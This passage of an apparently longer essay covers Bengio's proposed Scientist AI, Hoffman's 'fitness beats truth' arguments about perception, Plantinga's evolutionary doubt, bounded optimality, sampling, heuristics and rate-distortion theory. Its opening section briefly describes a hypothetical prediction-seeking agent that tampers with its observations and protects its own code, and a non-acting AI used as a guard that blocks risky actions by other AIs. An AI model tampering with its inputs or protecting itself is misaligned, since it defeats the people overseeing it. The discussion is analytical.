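*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a different kind of truth-seeking system called Scientist AI. It would explain the world from observations but would not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. In June 2025, when the idea was still a research plan, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

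Scientist AI is closer to Solomonoff's predictor than to the knowledge-seeking agent. It would not starve a town to see what happened, because it would have no plans and would not choose its own experiments. The prediction-seeking agent also aims only at accurate predictions, but it can choose actions that raise its score, so it tampers with its observations and protects its own code. If Scientist AI is safer than Musk's version, it is because it does not act, rather than because it gives truth more weight.

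Keeping a predictor passive may be difficult because its answers can affect the outcome. Telling the forager that she will clear the stream, for example, makes her more likely to clear it. A system trained for accuracy might therefore come to favour self-fulfilling answers. Its designers could reduce this risk by scoring it only on answers that nobody saw before the outcome was known.

It is harder to control what other people do with the system. Anyone with access to a good enough predictor could ask it which available action would lead to the most reward, take that action, report the result and ask again. Hutter built AIXI by adding the same loop to Solomonoff induction.

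## Whether natural selection favours seeing the world accurately

Designers choose a formal agent's objective, whereas natural selection shaped animals' senses and brains by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. Many vision scientists think that this process made perception accurate. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues quote Stephen Palmer, who writes in his textbook that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate". They also quote Zygmunt Pizlo and colleagues, who compare perception without accuracy to physics without conservation laws. Prakash and his co-authors, who include the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, argue that natural selection instead tends to drive accurate perception to extinction.

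The dispute is about veridical perception, which preserves real structure in the world, such as the order of quantities. An animal can get the quantities wrong and still perceive veridically in this sense. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that is safer because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. If the animal shrinks every distance by a third, the nearer of two predators still looks nearer. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Hoffman goes much further, because he thinks perception may not preserve even the order of quantities.

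### Perception as an interface

Hoffman's interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) point out that icons help people use a computer even though their colours, shapes and positions don't generally resemble anything in the hardware or software. A file with a blue icon in the corner of the screen is not itself blue or in the corner of the machine. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's complexity. According to the theory, perception hides reality in the same way, and even space, time and physical objects may be part of the interface.

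Natural selection shapes this interface through fitness payoffs, which depend on the animal and what it is doing as well as on the world. In an example from *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), eucalyptus leaves nourish a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and give no benefit to a koala or person looking for a mate.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. Suppose there are eleven levels of salinity, and that laying eggs at each level, from freshest to saltiest, is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees every pool as either red or green. If levels 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red, green pools are worth 17.6 on average and red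 ones 4. This colouring ignores the order of the levels, since the freshest and saltiest pools look the same. A frog with veridical perception would see red on one side of a single boundary and green on the other. At best, it could see levels 4 to 11 as green, and those pools are worth only 12.5 on average.

Hoffman and his colleagues found the same thing in simulations, where perceptual systems tuned to payoffs took over and accurate ones almost disappeared. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adds the mathematical result that, when the world has many states, a payoff function chosen at random is very unlikely to preserve their order. For example, eleven different payoffs can be arranged in 39,916,800 ways, and only two rise or fall steadily. But this treats every arrangement as equally likely, whereas in nature, frogspawn that does well at one level of salinity will usually do nearly as well at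 a slightly different level.

### Three foods and two signals

In a 2017 draft, Prakash and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an animal that has to choose between two meals. There are three foods, and the animal can't tell directly which one it is looking at. It receives one of two signals, A or B, and each food can produce either. The draft gives probabilities, which amount to the following numbers for a typical 28 meals.

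| Food | Fitness from eating it | Meals giving signal A | Meals giving signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Middling | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 9 |

An animal using the strategy that the draft calls "Truth" works out which food most probably produced each signal, and then acts as if that food were certainly there. It takes A to mean the middling food and B to mean the poor one, so it chooses A. The average fitness from meals that give signal A is

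(1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 65/13 = 5

An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy compares the average fitness from each signal. For B this is

(3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 99/15 = 6.6

It therefore chooses B and does better. A population of Truth animals that competed with Fitness-only animals for these meals would die out.

### What the theorem shows to be worse

The names of the strategies are misleading. As Prakash and colleagues define them, both animals calculate the posterior probability of each of the three foods. The Fitness-only animal uses all three probabilities to weight the payoffs, though the paper says it makes no attempt to estimate the true state of the world. The Truth animal keeps only the most probable food, so when it gets signal B, it ignores a one-in-five chance that the food is worth 20.

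The losing animal, Truth, also has the less accurate beliefs under the usual measures of accuracy. If we treat its best guess as a credence of 1 and add up the Brier penalties for the three foods, its average penalty is about 0.71, compared with about 0.51 for an animal that keeps the whole posterior. Under the logarithmic score, Truth's penalty is infinite whenever it guesses wrong. The forager who kept her credences separate from her utilities would also have chosen signal B. So the example shows that acting on a best guess is worse than acting on all one's information, and people who value accurate credences can accept this.

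Prakash and colleagues have reason to define Truth as choosing the most probable scene. This is a standard way to model vision, and it gives the best chance of identifying the right scene. People also see a scene in one particular way, not as a range of possibilities. If perception has to settle on one interpretation before the animal knows what is at stake, it loses information the animal could have used. But the loss comes from settling too early, and an interface that reported only one icon could lose information in the same way.

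The theorem compares how two animals with the same senses rank the same signals, so it doesn't test whether signals that preserve the order of things in the world do worse than signals that scramble it. Prakash and colleagues treat the ranking as part of perception, but an animal could rank signals by expected fitness whether or not they preserved any order.

Hoffman's best reply is that the Fitness-only animal doesn't need to calculate anything. Selection could simply give it a preference for signal B, and it would average 6.6 without any beliefs about food. This is right as long as the payoffs stay the same. If the rich food becomes worthless, signal A is worth about 3.5 on average and signal B only 2.6, so animals with the inherited preference choose the worse meal until selection changes that preference. An animal that keeps its credences about the foods can switch as soon as it learns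 the new payoff.

According to the draft, Fitness-only keeps its advantage when payoffs change because both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment. That holds for an animal that always knows the current payoffs and recalculates, but not for one that merely inherited a preference. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues model a changing environment and find that picking up apparently useless information raises fitness up to a point, even when it takes no more bits than ignoring it would.

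*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the published version, states in its abstract that Fitness-only does consistently better than Truth if perception involves inference to states of the objective world. Hoffman and his co-authors reject that assumption. They think perceptual inference takes place among representations that may not resemble the world at all, and they use both strategies only to test the standard view. But Fitness-only relies on inference to the real state of the world as much as Truth does, so its better performance is not evidence against such inference.

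### How often Fitness-only wins

A single example can't show that Truth usually loses, so the draft also offers a general bound. Over all possible fitness functions and starting probabilities, it claims, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of different signals the animal can receive. The bound is about 0.78 for ten signals and 0.98 for a hundred.

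In the proof, two animals take turns choosing a territory. If the two strategies have different favourites, Fitness-only does better whichever type of animal it meets. If they have the same favourite, a Fitness-only animal may have to settle for its second choice, and its dominance is no longer guaranteed. The bound therefore depends on the probability that the favourites coincide. With n signals, there are n ways for this to happen. Prakash and colleagues divide n by n(n − 1)/2, which gives 2/(n − 1), and subtract the result from 1 to get the bound.

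This is a mistake, because n(n − 1)/2 counts only pairs of different signals, which leaves out every case where the favourites coincide. In the food example n is 2, so the "probability" that they coincide comes out as 2. If each strategy chose its favourite independently and at random, the right figure would be n out of n² pairs, or 1/n. The bound would then be (n − 1)/n, which is even better for Hoffman. But the choices are not independent, since both strategies use the same payoffs and the same posterior. If the most probable source of a signal is very nutritious, the signal's average payoff will tend to be high. The draft also doesn't say how to pick a fitness function at random from all possible ones, so the probability has no definite value.

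A strategy could also have a high probability of winning but only a negligible advantage. If each signal can come from only one state of the world, Truth and Fitness-only always make the same choice. The general proof excludes this case by assuming a continuous world, which a limited number of signals can't fully resolve. But suppose salinity varies continuously from 0 to 100, each signal covers an equal band, and fitness changes by at most 1 per unit of salinity. The Truth animal's estimate of a band's average fitness is wrong by at most the width of the band, so its choice falls short of the best one by at most twice that width. With four bands the shortfall could be as much as 50, but with a hundred it is at most 2. Adding signals may therefore make the two strategies disagree more often, while reducing the most fitness the Truth animal can lose when they do.

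### One set of senses for many goals

The case for interfaces is stronger in the frog example, where the perceptual systems do differ. But that frog only lays eggs. Berke and colleagues note that it might also eat fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Suppose feeding is worth 20 at the freshest level and 2 less at each saltier level, down to 0 at the saltiest.

| Pools that look green | Laying eggs: green, red | Feeding: green, red |
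|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 to 8 | 17.6, 4 | 10, 10 |
| Levels 4 to 11 | 12.5, 4 | 7, 18 |

When the first frog is hungry, the colours it sees don't help it choose a pool. The second frog can look for green pools when it has eggs to lay and red ones when it wants food. If both tasks are equally common and each frog can always find a pool of the colour it wants, the second averages 15.25 and the first 13.8. The first frog still averages more if more than about 61 per cent of decisions concern eggs.

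Hoffman and Manish Singh considered this possibility in 2012. They saw "no principled reason why" more fitness functions should lead to veridical perception, but left the question open until someone modelled it. Berke and colleagues tested it with simulations that closely followed those behind the interface theory. Each agent saw each of 11 resources, which had a fixed order, as either red or green. A simulation began with 1,000 agents whose colourings were random. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 resources, and knew which payoff function applied to each choice. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, and mutations occasionally changed how their offspring coloured a resource. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations, and Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions they tried.

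With one payoff function, the most common colouring at the end was veridical in 8 per cent of simulations. This mostly happened by luck, when the best resources lay near one end of the order. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five payoff functions, passed 50 per cent with 200, and reached 97 per cent with 2,000.

An animal could gain from veridical perception with fewer than 2,000 different tasks, because many of these randomly chosen payoff functions were nearly the same. In separate simulations with only two functions, the result depended mostly on how similar they were. Veridical colourings won in about 10 per cent of simulations when the functions were almost identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth. Two tasks, such as laying eggs and hunting larvae, may therefore be enough to favour veridical perception if they reward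 different kinds of pool.

In these simulations, a colouring counts as "veridical" if no red resource lies between green ones and no green resource lies between red ones, which is a weak requirement. (Berke and colleagues count 24 such colourings, but there seem to be only 22: 20 with one boundary and 2 that use a single colour.) With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the final agents divided the resources into a group of five and a group of six. Such an agent can tell high from low, but it cannot tell the lowest resource from the fifth lowest. Berke and colleagues conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all", although their agents perceive much less than that.

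The result also depends on neighbouring resources having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues say that if payoffs varied randomly, they would expect no colouring to win. They defend the assumption by asking why an animal would perceive a quantity that had no regular connection with its fitness. The assumption seems reasonable, and it makes the simulations more realistic than counting all possible payoff functions equally would. But it also means that perception preserves an order already present in the payoffs.

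### Whether perception changes with the goal

Each agent in these simulations has to use the same colouring for every task, although it can respond to the colours differently from task to task. Without this rule, a frog could see pools one way when hungry and another way when ready to lay eggs. The results for a single payoff function would then apply to each task, because each would have its own interface.

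Berke and colleagues support the rule with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Vision seems to ignore what the viewer knows or wants. Some experiments have appeared to show otherwise, such as one in which hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the first group had guessed what answer was expected. Researchers still disagree about whether goals can change perception, and Berke and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the view that goals can't.

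An animal could also be an exception to the rule without changing how anything looks. Berke and colleagues note that if it perceives more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension can serve a single task. The frog might taste whether water is good for eggs and smell whether it contains larvae, and neither sense would need to preserve the order of salinity. Their argument therefore works best for animals whose goals greatly outnumber their senses. They think people are like this, but that the interface theory may be right about dung beetles, for example.

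### Ecological veridicality

The preprint *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how many distinctions an animal's representation of the world should make. It starts from the animal's task ecology, meaning the tasks the animal faces and how often it faces each. A representation is ecologically veridical if it keeps apart every pair of world states that the animal must distinguish for these tasks. It can merge any other pair without harming performance on those tasks.

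Dalla Riva measures how much two states differ for the animal by squaring the difference between their payoffs on each task, then averaging the squares according to how often each task occurs. If the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often, the freshest and saltiest pools, which are equally bad for eggs but differ by 20 for feeding, have an average squared difference of (0² + 20²)/2 = 200. Levels 5 and 6 differ by 1 for eggs and 2 for feeding, which gives (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. Confusing the extremes is 80 times as harmful as confusing levels 5 and 6, if all the levels are equally common and each pair would otherwise be seen separately. If the frog only laid eggs, confusing the extremes would do no harm.

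Dalla Riva proves that an animal can avoid all such losses only if it has a separate percept for each group of states that its tasks require it to tell apart. New tasks can increase the number of groups but never reduce it. An animal with too few percepts does best to merge the states whose differences matter least, and this need not preserve their order. Dalla Riva applies this to the simulations by Berke and colleagues, where two colours were too few to distinguish eleven resources and the best division into two groups evolved.

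The theory also offers a different view of the interface results. With a single task, a frog that sees only whether a pool is good for eggs makes no errors about payoffs, provided it has a percept for each different payoff. But a frog that sees every level of salinity separately makes no errors either, so selection favours neither frog unless the extra percepts use up limited capacity or are harder for mutation to reach.

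Evolution may also miss the best possible representation. Dalla Riva proves that selection leads towards the best one that mutations can reach. In simulations with eleven states and eleven percepts, about 63 per cent of agents ended up distinguishing every state when the tasks made all the states clearly different. When some states differed only slightly for the agents' purposes, the share fell to 17 per cent or close to zero. Mutations kept merging those states, and the mergers reduced fitness too little for selection to remove them.

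The theory assumes that fitness falls in proportion to the average squared error in estimating payoffs, which limits its conclusions about accuracy. Under this assumption, the frog loses fitness if it confuses a pool worth 19 with one worth 20, even if it would choose either over every other pool in reach. A theory based on the frog's choices might require it to distinguish fewer payoffs.

The theory also doesn't require perception to preserve order when the animal has enough percepts. If the frog saw the eleven salinities as eleven colours in no particular order, its perception would be perfectly ecologically veridical but would fail the test that Hoffman and Berke use. Hoffman could accept this and give up little, since desktop icons also keep files apart without resembling them. The theory settles only which distinctions perception should preserve. It leaves open whether perception resembles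 the world in any other way, although Dalla Riva presents it as resolving the dispute between Hoffman and Berke.

The standard natural selection provides depends on context. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bat and a primate in the same forest, which face different tasks and so need to make different distinctions, though neither has to be mistaken about the forest.

### Knowing which way to correct

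In a 2015 commentary that Dalla Riva quotes, Barton Anderson objects that an animal has to keep its own condition within limits during its lifetime. Both too much and too little water can kill it. If an interface shows only how good or bad the animal's water level is, thirst and waterlogging look the same, and the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to drink. Anderson concludes that perception needs to track the quantity itself, so that the animal can tell which way to correct it.

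The draft by Prakash and colleagues suggests a reply, since it lets fitness depend on the kind of action as well as on the world and the animal's state. Drinking has a high payoff for a thirsty animal and a low one for a waterlogged animal, so an interface tuned to that payoff would distinguish the two states. This saves the claim that selection tunes perception to fitness. But if perception has to guide both drinking and getting rid of water, it distinguishes too little water from too much, as an accurate gauge would, which makes Anderson's case a small version of the argument from many tasks.

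Berke and colleagues cite Jonathan Cohen's commentary from the same year, among others, for the complaint that Hoffman mischaracterises veridicality. The egg-laying frog shows why the definition matters. If each colour represents a range of neighbouring salinities, the interface frog's red percept is misleading, because it groups the freshest pools with the saltiest. If green represents "good for eggs", the frog is right nearly every time. A pool can be good for a frog's eggs as a matter of fact, just as water can be drinkable for a human. We therefore can't tell whether the frog misperceives the pool until we know what its percepts represent.

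Prakash and colleagues would reply that human perception presents the world in terms of shapes, colours and motions, and that we wrongly take this to be the right language for describing reality. The reply is fair for animals like us, whose experience doesn't seem to be about payoffs, but it needs a reason to think that the language is wrong. If accuracy made no difference to selection, we would lose one reason to think that the world contains objects with shapes, without gaining a reason to think it doesn't.

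### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has used evolution to raise a broader doubt, about belief as well as perception. He argues against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. If naturalism and evolution are both true, he says, our ways of forming beliefs are probably unreliable, or at least we can't tell how likely they are to be reliable. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including naturalism, so she can't rationally go on believing it. Plantinga doesn't reject evolution. He thinks a believer in God can trust her mind because God would have ensured that evolution produced reliable minds.

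Plantinga argues that selection acts on behaviour, and that many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same behaviour. In his best-known example, a prehistoric man called Paul runs away from a tiger. Paul might believe that the tiger is dangerous and want to live, or he might want to pet it and believe that running away is the best way to do so. He survives either way. Plantinga concludes that we can't infer from survival whether a belief is true, so we might as well give each belief a probability of one half of being true. If a person has 1,000 independent beliefs of this kind, the probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

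The weak point is the word "independent". Paul uses the same beliefs for many purposes. If he thinks running away is how to pet an animal, he will also run away from his dog when he wants to pet it, and he may walk up to a bear if he ever wants to avoid being petted. He would need a different false belief to correct each mistake, and the corrections would have to keep working in situations his ancestors never met. True beliefs about where animals are and what they do would serve all these purposes. This is the argument from many tasks, applied to beliefs instead of percepts.

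Plantinga has a deeper version of the argument that avoids this objection. Selection acts on brain states because of how they move the body. If a brain state would have caused the same movement whatever it was about, selection can't affect what it is about or whether it is true. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what gives a belief its content. Some philosophers think that a state is about tigers partly because tigers usually cause it and it guides behaviour towards them. On their view, the content of Paul's belief can't vary freely while everything else stays the same. Plantinga's conclusion is much harder to avoid for someone who thinks that content is separate from a state's causes and uses.

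Even if selection favours true beliefs about tigers, it has not tested our beliefs about naturalism, distant galaxies or the origin of species. Jerry Fodor, who took the opposite view to Plantinga, says in a passage quoted in *Fusions of Consciousness* that nothing in the scientific worldview even suggests that cognition has any proper function other than forming true beliefs. But this gives us no positive evidence that cognition is reliable. A better answer is that people reach these theoretical beliefs with methods they can check, such as counting, measuring and comparing independent observers. Plantinga would object that the checking relies on the same faculties that are in doubt. It does, but so does a believer's reasoning when she concludes that God made it reliable.

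### Whether Hoffman's argument defeats itself

Hoffman faces a similar problem. He uses evolutionary theory to argue that perception hides reality. But people learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and DNA, which on his theory are icons. If we shouldn't trust what we see, we seem to lose our grounds for believing in evolution, and therefore for accepting his argument.

Hoffman and Prakash (2014) raise this worry themselves in *Objects of Consciousness*. They reply that the core of evolution is universal Darwinism, an abstract process of variation, selection and retention that doesn't require DNA or animals' bodies to exist when nobody perceives them. The models behind the interface theory need only this process.

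The reply makes the models consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that they apply to us. The abstract process applies to things that vary, compete and leave copies of themselves. To conclude that it applies to human perception, we need evidence that our perceptual systems have such a history, and all our evidence comes from fossils, living animals and genes. Hoffman must therefore allow that perception reveals at least some of the real structure of the past, such as which forms descended from which. He then needs a reason for trusting perception about descent but not about shape or distance.

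Hoffman could instead argue by reductio, assuming that perception is accurate and showing that this leads to a contradiction. He would argue that if perception is accurate, then biology is roughly right, and if biology is right, the theorem shows that perception is not accurate. So perception can't be accurate. Hoffman can make this argument without believing in fossils, so the self-defeat objection doesn't apply. But the argument still depends on the second step, that evolution would have made perception inaccurate. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its winning strategy keeps more information about the world than the losing one, and the simulations support it only for animals with few goals or with a separate interface for each goal.

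## What an agent with limited computation should compute

A frog that can see only two colours has to treat some different pools as the same. Every real mind has similar limits on its time, memory and experience, and on the efficiency account, an ideal mind does as well as possible within them. AIXI doesn't face this problem because it has unlimited computation and can consider every course of action.

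Economists used to make a similar assumption about people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon describes their "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant to his choice and can calculate which option is best. Simon doubted that real people or firms resemble economic man. He proposed studying bounded rationality, or sensible choice by agents with limited knowledge and computing ability. His best-known suggestion is satisficing, in which an agent decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that standard. A forager looking for water might settle for the first clean pool she finds within an hour's walk.

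Satisficing does not specify how high the standard should be. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that Simon's work let people calculate the best standard for certain problems, but object that it gave no general account of how to design a limited agent.

### From the best belief to the best program

Russell and Subramanian discuss three older ideals before giving their own. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment given its information, which no real agent can do if working out the action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best thinking to do before each action, but this choice also takes time and may be harder than the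 original problem.

Their solution is to choose a whole program instead of an action or a piece of thinking. Let M be a machine, and let L be the set of programs that M can run. Running a program l on M produces some behaviour at each moment, which may be to do nothing while it is still thinking. In an environment E, this behaviour leads to a history of the world with some utility U. If each environment has probability p(E), the value of the program is

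V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs l in E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program in L with the highest V. V already accounts for any loss from slow thinking, because the world changes while the program runs. A chess program that searches for the perfect move until its clock runs out has a low V because it loses.

At least one program must have the highest value, but nobody may be able to find it. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which has room for 2^67,108,864 different programs, and say that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best one for chess. They do solve some simpler problems. Suppose a forager can judge a pool in three ways:

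| Test | Minutes | Average value of the resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Look for scum | 1 | 6 |
| Taste a drop | 5 | 9 |
| Boil a sample | 20 | 10 |

If each minute subtracts 0.1 from a test's value, the three tests are worth 5.9, 8.5 and 8.0, so she should taste a drop. If night is falling and each minute subtracts 1, they are worth 5, 4 and −10, so she should only look. Russell and Subramanian prove that, when every minute subtracts the same amount, the best program for a decision of this kind runs only the procedure that is worth most after the subtraction.

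If an agent doesn't know when she will have to stop computing, she can do better by starting with a rough guess. Suppose a lion will arrive at a random moment in the next ten minutes, and she can act on her best verdict so far when she hears the lion. A five-minute test whose verdict is worth 10 has a 50 per cent chance of finishing, so its expected value is 5. If she first spends a minute on a rough test worth 5, she has a 50 per cent chance of acting on the rough verdict and a 40 per cent chance of finishing both tests, for an expected value of 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. The rough test is therefore worth running, even though it adds nothing to the verdict she would reach with enough time.

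Bounded optimality therefore doesn't require an agent to hold the best belief that the evidence supports. Russell and Subramanian start from the agent's actions, and allow that it may have no beliefs. The standard depends on the machine, the environments and the utility function, but once these are fixed, which program is best doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Deciding from a few samples

Psychologists have applied this idea to people. Lieder (2020) defines resource rationality as using the mental strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources, and takes the mathematics from Russell and Subramanian. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the definition into a research method. A researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations available, and how much of the mind's resources each one uses, then works out the best strategy and checks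 whether people use it.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. Suppose the forager comes to a fork where exactly one trail leads to water. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that it is the left one, but she can't calculate that figure. She can only imagine possible situations, and in each one there is a 70 per cent chance that the water is on the left. These are random samples from her posterior. She draws an odd number of them and takes the trail that leads to water in most of them.

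With one sample, she picks the left trail 70 per cent of the time, so her chance of finding water is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the chance that at least two favour the left is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and her chance of finding water is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 ≈ 0.61. Even if she knew the exact posterior, it would be only 0.70.

She will meet many forks, some easier than others. Vul and colleagues assume that the probability of the likelier option is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across these forks. If each walk takes 20 seconds, each sample takes one second, and only a correct choice earns anything, she can expect the following results over 1,000 seconds.

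| Samples per choice | Choices that are right | Choices made | Right choices made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 47.6 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 43.5 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 40.0 | 28.6 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 8.3 | 6.2 |

The first sample brings two-thirds of the improvement that knowing the posterior perfectly would bring. A hundred more samples bring most of the rest but take far longer. One sample is best when the walk takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. For shorter walks she should guess, and for longer ones she should draw more samples. Samples are more valuable when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, she should draw three samples before a 20-second walk.

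A single sample is a poor basis for a credence. If she became certain of whatever she imagined, her average Brier penalty would be 1/3, worse than the 1/4 she would get by always having a credence of 0.5. She would still choose better than someone who tossed a coin. If she instead treated the sample as weak evidence, with a credence of 2/3 in the trail it favours, her average penalty would fall to 2/9, but her choice would be the same.

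People seem to make some judgements this way. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, but individual answers were spread out like random samples from the posterior. In another experiment, the proportion of people who put an object in a category matched the ideal predictions almost perfectly, although each person seemed to use only one or a few rules.

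People might draw few samples because they can't draw more, so this pattern doesn't show that they do it because it is efficient. The calculation assumes that samples from the correct posterior are available and that each takes a known amount of effort to draw, although producing even one may be difficult. It also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad.

### When a simpler model predicts better

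In the sampling example, more thinking always made a choice more accurate, and the only reason to stop was its cost. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using more information can make predictions worse even if it costs nothing. Their explanation starts from a standard result in statistics, the bias-variance decomposition:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

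Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average estimate across all the data samples it might have received. Variance measures how much its estimates change from sample to sample. Noise is random variation in the quantity it predicts, which no method can remove.

Suppose a pool will dry up in exactly 20 days, so there is no noise. A simple method estimates 17 or 19 days with equal probability, depending on which days the forager observed. Its average estimate is 18, so its squared bias is 4, and each estimate is 1 day from that average, so its variance is 1. A more flexible method estimates 17 or 23 days, also with equal probability. Its average estimate is 20, so it has no bias, but each estimate is 3 days from that average, so its variance is 9. The simple method predicts better despite its bias, because its average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, while the flexible method's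 is 0 + 9 = 9.

With more data, the flexible method can become the better choice for the forager. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, doubling the data brings the error of both methods to 4.5, and tripling it brings the simple method's error to about 4.3 and the flexible method's to 3.

Gigerenzer and Brighton apply this to heuristics, which are simple procedures that ignore some of the available information. One of their examples is an ant that estimates the area of a possible nest by running around it and leaving a scent trail. It later returns, takes a different path, and judges the area by how often it crosses the old trail. When researchers halved the area, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often.

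Their main evidence concerns take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things has more of some quantity. Suppose a person has to say which of two German cities is larger. She has a list of cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and she starts with the one that has most often given the right answer. If only one city has the cue, she chooses it and stops. If both or neither have it, she goes to the next cue. Another rule, tallying, looks at all the cues but is simpler in one respect, because it counts them equally.

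In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression, the standard method for giving each cue its own weight, on 20 data sets covering topics such as school dropout rates. They fitted each method to part of a data set and tested its predictions on the rest. Regression fitted the first part best, but on average take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately, followed by tallying. The differences were only a few percentage points. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the others used 7.7. When Gigerenzer and Brighton asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, all of them expected take-the-best to lose.

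Because regression may have been too weak a comparison, *Homo heuristicus and the Bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) reports tests of take-the-best against more powerful learning methods, including two that build decision trees. The tasks were to compare German cities by population, houses by price, Galapagos islands by biodiversity and mammals by lifespan. Take-the-best did better for most amounts of training data, but none of the training sets had more than about 80 items. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 natural data sets and found that simple rules learn a lot from only a few examples.

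A variant of take-the-best helps to explain these results. It uses the same cues but does more work to order them, checking how useful each one is when the earlier ones have failed to decide. This made its predictions about the German cities worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton then compared the two versions in artificial environments where they could measure bias and variance separately. The simpler version predicted better in one environment and worse in another, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference both times.

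Less-is-more results are compatible with Good's theorem, which says that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The theorem assumes an agent that keeps every hypothesis and weights each by its credence. Regression chooses the one set of weights that best fits the data, much as the Truth animal acted on its single best guess about food. An agent that averaged over all its hypotheses would have no reason to ignore a free cue. A limited agent often can't do that, so its choice may be between a simple rule and a complicated method that mishandles the evidence.

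An agent also doesn't have to ignore cues to reduce variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer mention ridge regression, which uses every cue but shrinks their weights. This adds some bias but lowers variance. Their evidence is good reason to think that a mind with little data should use a biased method, but weaker reason to think that the method should be a heuristic.

### What to discard when memory is limited

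Even an agent that understood the evidence perfectly might not have room to store it. Rate-distortion theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest amount of information an agent must keep if its errors are not to exceed some limit. The "rate" is the number of bits that the memory carries about the facts, and the "distortion" is a number for how bad each error is. If X is the facts and Y is what the agent remembers, the rule is

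R(D) = the smallest I(X; Y) for which the average distortion is at most D

where I(X; Y), called the mutual information, is how many bits of uncertainty about the facts the memory removes.

Suppose the forager has tested 100 pools, half of which are foul in no particular pattern. Remembering all the results perfectly takes 100 bits. If she has only 50, she could remember half the pools perfectly and toss a coin for the others, which would lead to about 25 errors. Shannon's theory shows that she can do much better by spreading the errors over all the pools. For a long list of this kind,

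R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) bits per pool

where D is the proportion of errors. This is half a bit when D is about 0.11, so she could get by with about 11 errors. (She could only approach this figure, and would need a much longer list and an elaborate code to come close.)

If errors and memory use both carry a penalty, the theory also gives the best error rate. Suppose the penalty for an error is three times the penalty for storing a bit. The total penalty per pool is then 3D + R(D), which is lowest when (1 − D)/D = 2³ = 8, so she should accept an error in about one pool in nine. For 100 pools the total is about 83, compared with 100 for a perfect memory and 150 for tossing a coin every time.

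The theory doesn't determine which errors are bad. The frog with two colours should divide pools into low and high salinity if distortion is measured by distance from the true level, but into middling and extreme salinity if distortion is measured by the loss from laying eggs in the wrong pool. A truth-seeking machine with a small memory could use the same mathematics, with the Brier score to measure distortion.

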